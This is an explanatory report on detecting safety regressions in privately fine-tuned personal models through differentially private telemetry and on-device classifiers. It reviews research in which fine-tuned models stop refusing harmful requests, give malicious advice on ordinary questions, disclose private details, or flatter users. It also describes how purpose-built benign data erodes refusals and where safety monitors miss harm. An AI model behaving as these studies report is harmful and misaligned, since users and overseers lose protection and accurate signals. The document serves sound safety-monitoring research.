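# Detecting safety regressions in privately fine-tuned models through differentially private telemetry

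## The monitoring problem and the privacy guarantee

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a narrower purpose, using far fewer examples than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts. A phone might fine-tune one on its owner's messages so that the replies it drafts sound like the owner. The phone then holds a personal model, which is a base model shared by many people and adapted to one of them, usually by adding a small set of weights called an adapter.

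Developers give base models safety training so that they refuse, for example, to help plan a poisoning. Fine-tuning changes the weights behind that refusal and can unintentionally weaken it. A safety regression occurs when a model, after fine-tuning, more often does something its developer trained it not to do.

A developer would ordinarily look for regressions by giving the fine-tuned model test prompts and reading its answers. When a personal model runs on someone else's phone, the developer has access to neither the model nor the conversations. It may have telemetry, the short reports that devices send to a developer about how software is behaving. Reports about private conversations are sensitive, so a careful developer adds enough random noise to them to satisfy a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The question is whether the developer can still reliably detect from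 the noisy reports that safety has worsened across the fleet, meaning all the personal models derived from one base model. Answering it requires combining evidence from fine-tuning experiments, theorems about private statistical tests, and published accounts of working telemetry systems.

### Why the developer cannot look

Complete training runs of a multi-billion-parameter model on a phone are very recent. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports such runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. Most of the timing runs trained an adapter on a user's product reviews to predict the ratings that user would give. Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, and a run on 987 reviews drained a full charge before finishing. Training on shorter histories of tagged films, with a median of 36 records, took a median of three minutes. Adapters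 trained on the phone improved personalisation scores as much as adapters trained on a server.

Training has two stages. On a server, the developer trains a task adapter on data from many users and merges it into the base weights. Each user's phone then trains a per-user adapter on the history it already holds, while the base weights stay frozen. The developer can test the merged model as thoroughly as it likes before sending it to phones, but it never receives the model that results from per-user training.

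Asking for the adapter back would probably expose some of the user data that on-device training was supposed to keep private. Geyko and colleagues cite work that reconstructs user data from gradients, the weight corrections that devices compute during training and, in some other schemes, send out. An adapter is an accumulation of such corrections.

Other groups are making the on-device step less demanding. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved the heaviest multiplications onto the phone's neural processing unit, a chip built for running models, so that training can run in the background. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) removes the need to train on the phone. The developer trains a second network in advance, and that network immediately turns a user's text into an adapter.

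None of this amounts to a fleet of privately fine-tuned models yet. Geyko and colleagues note that the models on today's phones ship with the same weights for every user.

Private fine-tuning in the cloud is closer to routine commercial use. It relies on trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor. Outsiders can check the code running inside them. Woodworth and Yao (2024), writing from Google in *Confidential Neural Computing*, explained that private fine-tuning is needed because personalised products depend on fine-tuning with sensitive user data. Google Cloud now markets confidential hardware for fine-tuning as well as for running models. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave provider, describes how customers of its client Workshop Labs submit sensitive training data to fine-tune open models.

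The large consumer systems also promise that the operator cannot see user data, though for running models rather than for changing their weights. Yagnik (2025) wrote in *Private AI Compute* that data in Google's sealed cloud is accessible to the user and "no one else, not even Google". Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists "no privileged runtime access" among the core requirements of Apple's equivalent. It also lists stateless computation, so Apple's cloud keeps nothing about a user between requests and has nowhere to store a personal model. Google's system was stateless too, but the company now plans to add a persistent memory for each user, with the keys held only on users' devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). A stored memory is not an adapter, but it raises much the same difficulty for monitoring, because the assistant's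 behaviour would depend on material that Google cannot read.

Some users will let the developer see their data. Starting with iOS 27, Apple asks people to opt in to training on their data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). Those who agree may well differ from those who refuse, so what a developer learns from volunteers may not hold for everyone else.

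Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, list questions a developer would want answered once a model runs on devices: whether it is drifting, whether it has hidden biases, and what its error rate is in real use. These are all questions about a population, and the equivalent question for safety is whether a larger share of users are getting unsafe replies than before. Drift is a more pressing concern with personal models because they can keep changing as their users' histories grow. According to *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026), earlier work on efficient adapters suited to devices did not study how stable the adaptation stays over time.

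### Two meanings of "privately fine-tuned"

The literature uses "privately fine-tuned" in two ways, which describe different problems. Here it means that somebody tuned the model on data the developer cannot see, and the privacy comes from where the training happened.

Elsewhere, "privately fine-tuned" usually means that the training algorithm added noise so that a person who later obtains the weights can infer little about any one training example. *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes private fine-tuning in this sense. Many devices jointly fine-tune a model, and each one clips its adapter matrices to a maximum size and adds Gaussian noise before sharing them.

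A model can be private in either sense without the other. An adapter that never leaves its owner's phone may have been trained without noise, and a developer that trains a shared model with noise can still test it directly on its own machines. Training with noise therefore does not help solve the monitoring problem. The methods below add noise to the reports about the model, regardless of how the model was trained.

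### Differential privacy

Suppose a developer reports that exactly 1,043 users got at least one unsafe reply in a week. Someone who knows the answer for every user but one, and counts 1,042 among them, can infer that the last user got one too. Nobody knows that much about all the other users, but two exact totals, taken just before and just after one person joins, also reveal whether that person got an unsafe reply.

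Differential privacy blocks this by making the output random. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E].$$

Changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so the factor limits decreases as well as increases. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses this form. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (Cummings, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser version that adds a small term δ to the right-hand side, so the probability can exceed the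 original bound by up to δ.

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but noisier results. The factor e^ε is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's data and thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular user got an unsafe reply. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published result can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, or 60% if ε is 5. These are worst cases, and most outputs change the estimate much less.

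The guarantee also limits what the developer can learn. Because no output can depend much on any one user, the outputs cannot reveal which users' models have regressed. Differentially private telemetry can support claims about the fleet as a whole, but any search for the faulty models has to happen on the devices.

A stated ε is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of privacy, which is what the system's designer chooses to count as "one person's data". Cummings and colleagues distinguish event-level privacy, where neighbouring datasets differ in a single data point, from user-level privacy, where they may differ in everything one user contributed. Suppose a system guarantees ε = 0.1 for each reply, and someone receives 500 replies in a week. If all 500 data points change together, the bound for that user is ε = 500 × 0.1 = 50, which gives no meaningful protection. Captain Compliance's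 *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a commercial guide to the US standards agency's guidelines on such guarantees, lists the unit of privacy with ε and δ among the components of a meaningful guarantee.

The usual way to release a number with this guarantee is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true value. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the number's sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most the number can change between neighbouring datasets.

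For a count of users the sensitivity is easy to find. One person is either in the count or not, so changing that person's data moves the total by at most 1, and noise of scale 1/ε suffices. The proof takes one line. The density of this noise at distance $x$ from zero is $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. If the true count is $c$ for one dataset and $c'$ for its neighbour, the ratio of the two densities at any published value $y$ is

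$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon|y-c|}}{e^{-\varepsilon|y-c'|}} = e^{\varepsilon(|y-c'|-|y-c|)}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon|c-c'|}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The noise does not grow with the number of users. At ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4, and it exceeds 5 in either direction less than 1% of the time, whether the true count is 10 or 10,000. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is ten times as large. If the developer counted unsafe replies instead of users, and one user could contribute up to 500 of them, user-level privacy would need noise of scale 500/ε. This is a strong reason to have each device reduce its week of data to one yes or no.

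The developer can compare the noisy count with a threshold, plot it or publish it without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee extends to anything computed from a differentially private output alone. Each new query of the same people's data does weaken the guarantee, because the privacy budgets of the queries add up.

The two standard arrangements differ in who adds the noise. Under central privacy, a trusted collector or sealed system receives the exact reports and adds noise once, to the total. Under local privacy, each device adds noise to its own report before sending it, for instance by sometimes flipping its answer.

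### The running example and the test

In a hypothetical fleet, each user's device sends one bit a week. The bit is 1 if a classifier on the device flagged any of that week's replies as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. In a healthy fleet 1% of the bits are 1, and after a regression 1.5% are. These rates are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements. The unit of privacy is one user for one week, and a single report changes the weekly count of 1s by at most 1.

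Tinfoil already has a similar system, but without the privacy guarantee. According to its *Security and Privacy FAQ*, automated safeguards inside the enclaves review the replies of the company's chat service. They may send Tinfoil a violation flag and a conversation ID that can be tied to the user's account, but not the content. The bit in the example carries less information, and noise hides whose it was.

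The weekly bit depends on how much people use the model as well as on how often its replies are flagged. If a typical user gets 100 replies a week, a 1% chance of at least one flag means about one flagged reply in 10,000, and the regressed rate of 1.5% means about 1.5 in 10,000. If everyone went from 100 replies a week to 200, the share of flagged users in a healthy fleet would rise to about 2%, well above the 1.5% that signals a regression. A developer using this signal would have to keep the number of replies constant, for example by having each device check the same number every week.

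The share also doesn't show how the trouble is spread across users. Cummings and colleagues model each user as having a personal rate, drawn at random from a population of rates. When each user contributes a single bit, the variance in their formula depends only on the average rate. A fleet where every user has a 1% chance of a flag each week and a fleet where one user in a hundred gets a flag every week therefore produce statistically identical weekly counts.

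The developer must decide from the count whether the fleet has regressed. The count varies by chance even without privacy noise, so any rule for raising an alarm will sometimes be wrong. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the rule signals a regression when there is none. Power is the probability that it signals a regression when there is one of a stated size. The example requires a false-alarm rate of 1% and 90% power to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. A test that meets this standard will detect larger rises more often and smaller ones less often.

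It is easy to achieve either a low false-alarm rate or high power alone. A rule that never raises an alarm, for example, has no false alarms but also no power. With 1,000 exact reports, a healthy fleet produces 10 flags on average and a regressed fleet produces 15. To keep the false-alarm rate under 1%, the developer must set the alarm threshold at 19 flags or higher, but a regressed fleet reaches 19 in only about 18% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch more regressions but raise more false alarms. The only way to improve both rates at once is to collect more reports, because the gap between the two averages then grows faster than the random variation around them.

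A test's sample complexity is the number of reports it needs to reach a given pair of error rates. Canonne and colleagues define it using the test's advantage, which is the probability that the test gives a particular verdict when that verdict is right minus the probability that it gives the same verdict when it is wrong. They require an advantage of at least two-thirds. The running example requires 0.90 minus 0.01, or 0.89, so it needs more reports than their threshold does. Their results give the rate at which the required number of reports grows as ε shrinks or as the two flag rates move closer together, but they leave out constant factors, so a developer who wants an actual number of users has to calculate it for the specific rates involved.

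## How much fine-tuning and personalisation change safety behaviour in experiments

The running example assumes that a regression raises the share of flagged users from 1% to 1.5%, but laboratory experiments usually measure the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers send the model a fixed list of such requests, and a second program judges the replies. Most papers call the result the attack success rate, even when the experiment involves no attack, so "harmful-answer rate" is a plainer name. Fine-tuning can leave this rate unchanged or raise it by more than 80 percentage points, and harmless training data alone can produce that whole range.

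### Harmless training data and refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, makes a model refuse less. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) credits it with showing this first. Qi et al. also found that fine-tuning on as few as ten deliberately harmful examples could break a model's safety training.

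Later experiments measured larger effects from fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, safety training on 10,000 prompts. They then trained adapters on three harmless datasets covering school maths problems (GSM8K), the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) and Python code. The rate of harmful answers, averaged over three lists of harmful requests, was 66.0% after training on maths, 46.4% after code and 6.2% after sentiment.

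Alssum and colleagues also repeated the training with a safeguard. During fine-tuning, the model kept revisiting a few hundred examples from its safety training and was penalised for any change in its outputs on them. This kept the harmful-answer rate at or below 0.7% on all three datasets, while maths accuracy dropped from 24.8% to 22%. The gap between 66.0% and 0.5% on maths is a fair estimate of how much plain fine-tuning weakened refusals. A developer that writes the training code for its users' phones could include the same safeguard. However, it can make the model refuse more harmless prompts, which a monitor that counts only harmful answers would not detect. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data, the safeguarded model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that merely looked alarming, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model.

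The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of dataset. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored every example in two harmless instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly. The score estimates how far one training step on the example pushes the weights towards those of a deliberately harmful model and away from those of a model with extra safety training. They sorted the examples by score, took five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate model on each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 79.82% of harmful questions after training on the riskiest Dolly group and 4.73% after training on the least risky. For Alpaca, the figures were 65.82% and 0.36%.

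Each personal model learns from a different person's data, so a fleet of these models would probably show some of this spread too. The spread would be less extreme because nobody sorts users by risk.

The same experiments suggest that safety can regress late in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues followed Qwen3-8B, another open model, as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Most of the weights' drift in the harmful direction happened while an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1, even though the drift had slowed. If personal models accumulate changes in the same way over repeated updates, a fleet of them could appear safe for a long time and then worsen quickly.

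*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found less damage from ordinary data. Three models were fine-tuned on 1,000 Alpaca examples, and a judge scored their replies to AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful help. The models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 after fine-tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B had scored 1.01 beforehand. Length of training may explain much of the disagreement. These models trained for 300 steps, whereas the recipe in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, ten passes over 1,000 examples in batches of eight, comes to about 1,250. The two groups also used different tests and judges, so this explanation is a guess.

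The damage grew when Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote harmless requests until the model tended to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers as the training targets. An automated content check flagged none of these examples, but average harm scores on AdvBench rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 across the three models, compared with about 4.6 to 4.7 for training on openly harmful data. They propose that the model learns to answer requests it would have refused, and then also answers those it ought to refuse.

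A smaller experiment of theirs supports this. They inserted four alarming keywords into harmless instructions, either scattered through the text or together at the end. Before training, the model refused both kinds at similar rates (91% and 94%). After training on the scattered version, it failed to refuse 69% of AdvBench's harmful prompts, compared with 5% after training on the other version. A model can learn to ignore a suspicious ending without changing how it treats anything else, but it can't ignore scattered words this way. Each condition used a single training run, so only the large difference between them is informative.

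Nobody's message history looks like this purpose-built data, but some people's comes closer than others'. A toxicologist or a crime novelist probably sees more needless refusals than most people, and fine-tuning on their accepted drafts would train the model against those refusals. Such examples would still have to make up most of the training data to have a large effect. In a training set of 1,000 examples, raising their share from 10% to 100% increased the rate of non-refusal on harmful requests from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase coming after the share passed 70%.

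The 94% figure counts every reply without a refusal phrase, including vague or useless ones, and the average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. A device that looks for missing refusals would therefore report a much bigger regression than one that grades the harm in the replies, even for the same model.

How far these results apply to phones depends on the amount of data. The film histories that Geyko and colleagues used for on-device training had a median of 36 records, far below the 1,000 to 10,000 examples in most of these experiments. *Safety Offset Learning* comes closest, with a set of runs that used 100 examples each. Training on ordinary examples left the harm score at 1.00, while training on rewritten examples, 88% of which the model had initially refused, raised it to 2.03. A short history can evidently make a model less safe, but only if the history is unusual.

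Speech models show the same dependence on the data, and voice recordings are an obvious source of training data for phones. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three speech models on random portions of a harmless question-answering dataset, which changed the AdvBench rate by between −1.7 and +28.1 points. They then trained on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests, all still harmless, and the rate for one model, Kimi-Audio, rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. Adding a written safety instruction to the prompt brought rates back to near zero.

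### Harmful habits that spread to ordinary questions

A model can also behave harmfully when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated topics. In their best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code may then give malicious advice in reply to ordinary questions. Roh and colleagues cite a rate of up to 50%.

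Open models seem much less prone to emergent misalignment. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) found that open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the original models. That is roughly a tenfold increase, but only about six more misaligned answers per thousand. The rate for open models is more relevant here because small open models are the most likely to be fine-tuned on a phone.

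### Privacy collapse

Some safety failures barely change a model's refusals. A personal assistant that reads emails, calendars and notes needs to judge what to share and with whom. For example, it should not put a colleague's diagnosis from private notes in an email to a client. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning can remove this judgement while the model still looks safe on a standard benchmark.

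One controlled experiment used 3,000 office-assistant requests, each with two useful answers. In one answer, the assistant asked before using the user's emails, files or logs. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. The researchers fine-tuned six models on each set of answers and tested them on PrivacyLens, 493 scenarios in which the model must classify sharing a particular piece of information as acceptable or unacceptable. After training on the answers that did not ask first, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.08% correct to 5.59%, and GPT-4o-mini from 84.18% to 1.56%. The least affected model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 64.48% to 39.58%.

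These figures are striking, but there are reasons to discount them:

- The test offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 5.59% means that the model had started to approve nearly every disclosure. On a second test, which has models write messages with a user's stored memories at hand, the relative loss averaged only 15%.
- The paper describes the training data as free of explicit privacy violations. The prompt that generated it, however, asked for answers that cross boundaries, along with a note of the norm each one violated.
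- The text puts the loss from the ask-first answers below 1.5%. The paper's own table of accuracies has three of the six models losing between 10 and 16 points after that training, so fine-tuning may do some harm whatever the data.

The results on existing datasets are smaller and more convincing. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 emotional conversations, and their PrivacyLens accuracy fell by 24.3% and 20.4% in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini went from about 84% correct to about 64%. Fine-tuning on customer-support conversations reduced accuracy by 17.1% and 18.9%. Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations increased GPT-4o-mini's loss to 33.3% but hardly changed GPT-4.1-mini's. A phone owner's message history is likely to be full of both emotion and personal details.

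The models trained on emotional and support conversations scored within 2% of their original results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of openly malicious tasks. They also did about as well as before on general knowledge, so a developer running only those two tests would have passed the models.

Maths data had the opposite effect, reducing PrivacyLens performance by only 1.7% but raising the harmful-answer rate to 66.0% in the LLaMA2-7B experiment. The models and training recipes differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are still a good reason not to use either test as a substitute for the other.

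### Profiles and memories in the prompt

A product can personalise a model without training it, by putting a user profile or past conversations into the prompt. Because this leaves the weights unchanged, the results are only indirect evidence about personal adapters. Prompting and training can have sharply different effects. Goel and colleagues found no significant loss of privacy judgement when they put up to 256 examples of overeager assistance in the prompt instead of training on them.

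Most research on personalised context concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They sent 3,298 messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user each message was written for. Without the profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding it raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini).

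The profile made little difference unless it matched the user. Putting a long technical conversation between the matching profile and the message cut the overall rise to 2.42 points. All the users were synthetic, and many messages used flattery, hostility or emotional appeals to press for agreement, so none of these rates predicts what real users would see.

The same paper includes an experiment that does change model weights. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge that rewarded qualities they expected to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and then with a judge that rewarded the opposite qualities. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.88% with the first judge and 36.93% with the second, a difference of only 2.95 percentage points.

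In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found more mixed results across nine models. They generated replies with and without an invented user's traits in the prompt, and a judge picked which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality. The results are preferences rather than failure rates, and 50% means no difference. On questions asking for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally validating 65.8% of the time. But it found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 26.8% of the time, so personalisation also made the models more likely to challenge that framing.

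In debates the effect went the other way, with the personalised reply more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs. In ten-round arguments, tested on one model, rebuttals built around the user's supposed personal experience made the model abandon its position significantly more often, but a profile alone did not. A fleet-wide count of "agreement" would combine these cases, so a rise in one could cancel a fall in another.

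### Training with privacy noise

Some personal models may be trained with differential privacy, the second sense of "privately fine-tuned", and the noise added in training could cause regressions of its own. Ramesh, Pillutla and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent for the model to have known about. They then had the model write an article on each topic and checked the individual claims.

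Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics were correct, compared with 37.7% after fine-tuning without noise. With noise, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned almost nothing new about these topics. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to what it already knew. This evidence suggests that private training reduces the benefit of fine-tuning without making a model much less accurate than it was before. The experiment did not test refusals, which the noise might affect differently.

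### What would reach the developer

A high harmful-answer rate may produce few weekly flags, because most people never send a harmful request. Suppose one user in 100 sends one such request a week, and fine-tuning raises the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 66% on every phone. The share of flagged users then rises by 1% of 65 percentage points, or 0.65 points. In the running example, that would take the flagged share from 1% to about 1.65%, close to the regression the test was designed to catch. A small rise in flags could therefore mean that models had stopped refusing most harmful requests on almost every phone. If only one user in 1,000 sends such a request, the same change adds 0.065 points, and the test would almost certainly miss it. If each device ran fixed test requests on its own model, the results would not depend on what users happen to ask.

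Failures on ordinary questions, by contrast, can occur in any reply. If Dickson's rates applied to all of a user's 100 weekly replies, and replies failed independently, the chance of at least one misaligned reply in a week would rise from about 7% to about 50%. The increase would be smaller in real use, because researchers choose test questions that tend to elicit misalignment. Even so, a failure rate that looks negligible in an experiment could be easy to see in weekly reports, if the classifier on the phone recognises the failure.

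A classifier that only detects answers to harmful requests would miss malicious advice on innocent questions, private details in an otherwise helpful email, flattery and factual errors. It would also miss changes in the values a model expresses, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed in *VISA* after fine-tuning three models on maths, medicine and law. The table sorts the main results by size, with a separate group for the losses that a standard safety benchmark did not detect.

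| Size | Change and model | Measure | Comparison | After | Visible to a refusal monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Maths data, LLaMA2-7B (Alssum and colleagues) | Harmful requests answered | 0.5% with safeguard | 66.0% | Yes |
| Large | Riskiest 1,000 Dolly examples, Llama-3.1-8B (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Harmful requests answered | 4.73% with least risky 1,000 | 79.82% | Yes |
| Large | Selected harmless speech, Kimi-Audio (Roh and colleagues) | Harmful requests answered | 4.62% before | 87.12% | Yes |
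| Large | Harmless requests that trigger refusals, Llama-3.1-8B (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | Harm score, 1 to 5 | 1.01 before | 2.82 | Yes |
| Large | Assistant that does not ask first, GPT-4.1 (Goel and colleagues) | Correct privacy judgements | 91.08% before | 5.59% | No |
| Small | Ordinary Alpaca data, Llama-3.1-8B (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | Harm score, 1 to 5 | 1.01 before | 1.13 | Barely |
| Small | Insecure code, open models (Dickson) | Misaligned answers | 0.07% before | 0.68% | No |
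| Small | Profile in the prompt, 14 models (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Inappropriate agreement | 0.18% to 47.88% before, by model | 6.97 points higher on average | No |
| Small | Training with noise at ε = 8, GPT-J 6B (Ramesh and colleagues) | Correct claims on new AI topics | 37.7% without noise | 31.6% | No |
| Invisible to standard tests | Emotional conversations, GPT-4o-mini (Goel and colleagues) | Correct privacy judgements | 84% before | about 64% | No |
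| Invisible to standard tests | Customer-support conversations, GPT-4o-mini (Goel and colleagues) | Correct privacy judgements | 84% before | about 70% | No |

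## Measuring one personal model on the device

A phone can measure a personal model's safety behaviour in two ways. It can run a classifier over the replies its owner receives and flag the unsafe ones, or it can give the personal model and the base model the same fixed set of test questions and compare their answers. Live flags count unsafe replies the owner received, but the count also depends on what the owner asks. Using fixed questions removes that influence but misses any failure the questions don't cover.

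### Flagging live replies

Small safety classifiers already run on phones. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) puts one inside a smartphone chat app. Shrinking a classifier seems to reduce its accuracy on standard tests only slightly. *Exstill* (2026) reports a score of 82.2 out of 100 on English replies for a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 83.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each score combines missed harm and false flags, but monitoring requires separate measurements of the two, because unsafe replies are so rare that false flags can outnumber correct ones.

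A classifier's sensitivity is the share of unsafe cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe cases it leaves alone. Let θ be the share of weekly bits that ought to be 1. The classifier flags a fraction of those weeks equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags a fraction 1 − specificity of the safe weeks, which make up 1 − θ of the total. The observed rate is the sum:

$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\theta).$$

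*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models. Collecting the terms in θ shows that the developer sees any change in the true rate multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J.

The running example has so far assumed a perfect classifier. Suppose instead that sensitivity is 90% and specificity 99%, so J is 0.89. In a healthy fleet, real flags make up 0.90% of reports and false ones 0.99%, for an observed rate of 1.89%. After the regression, the observed rate is about 2.34%. The gap shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.445 percentage points, but flags are nearly twice as common in a healthy fleet, so their number varies more by chance. Without privacy noise, the test now needs about 13,000 reports instead of about 6,000. Most of the increase comes from false flags. The test would need about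 6,700 reports with the misses alone and about 11,200 with the false flags alone.

Those error rates apply to a whole week, whereas published ones usually apply to a single reply or request. If a phone checks 100 replies a week and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, independently, 63% of users with perfectly safe models get flagged each week. To reach a weekly specificity of 99%, the phone can wrongly flag only about one safe reply in 10,000.

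Published tests don't come close to establishing that. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that were each allowed to flag up to 5% of safe replies. Their own caught 93.2% of harmful replies, and the next best caught 65.7%. Their classifier also needs a data-centre GPU. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), designed to run on a processor and a neural accelerator together, wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless items and missed 6 of 369 violations in a test from its own domain. That is a good result, but 238 harmless items are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100.

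Checking one random reply each week would keep false flags from accumulating, but it makes the signal far too weak. With the same 90% and 99% rates, the test needs about 66 million reports to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1.5 in 10,000 against a background of 1% false flags.

A two-stage check is more promising. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a lightweight first-stage guard that scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower reasoning model. The guard reads the chat model's internal activations, which adds at most 2.26% to running time on a large server model. However, Alibaba trained the guard on a frozen model's activations, and a personal model's adapter changes those activations. Fine-tuning could therefore change the error rates of the guard meant to monitor it.

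Subtle harm is harder to catch. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 59.4% and a specificity of 94.9% on 498 companion chats. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge for transaction agents in production caught roughly a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. When a judge flags nothing, the true rate remains largely unknown until a person checks. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that each of seven monitors caught a smaller share of the harmful requests a model answers than of those it refuses.

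A developer who knows both error rates can solve the formula for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction and estimates the error rates from a calibration set with known labels. The correction does not reduce the number of reports needed, because dividing by J enlarges the gap and the random variation by the same factor. It also requires the error rates to stay constant, which the developer cannot check by labeling private conversations. If specificity fell from 99% to 98.5% in a fleet with no regression, the observed rate would rise by 0.495 percentage points, slightly more than in the real regression.

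### When users change what they ask

Specificity can fall even if the classifier and the model stay the same, because some topics produce more false flags than others. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) flagged none of the harmless coding and maths prompts in its tests, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the open-ended instructions in Alpaca, depending on the underlying model. A fleet whose owners switched from asking about spreadsheet formulas to asking for general advice would therefore send more flags.

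The requests themselves also differ in risk. Write $q_x$ for the share of requests on topic $x$ and $r_x$ for the model's flag rate on that topic. The overall flag rate per reply is

$$\sum_x q_x r_x .$$

A regression raises $r_x$, but a change in $q_x$ can produce the same total. Suppose, with invented rates, that the classifier flags 1 in 1,000 replies about health and 1 in 20,000 replies about anything else. If health questions grow from 5% to 10% of all requests, the share of users with a flag in a 100-reply week rises from about 0.97% to 1.44%. This increase is almost as large as the regression in the running example, even though no model has changed. Having each device check the same number of replies guards against changes in how much people use the model, but not against changes in what they ask about.

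Such shifts do occur. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Its similarity score, which falls towards 0 as two sets of prompts diverge, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between regions. A launch in a new country might therefore disturb a monitor more than a year of ordinary drift. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual users brought a wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including more questions about health and mental health.

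### Putting the same questions to both models

With a fixed test, the developer chooses the questions, so $q_x$ cannot change. The phone asks each question of the personal model and of the base model, then takes the difference in failure rates:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_{\text{personal}}(x_i)-f_{\text{base}}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it passes. What the owner asked that week appears nowhere in the formula. The owner's data can affect $D$ only through the adapter, which is the thing the developer wants to measure.

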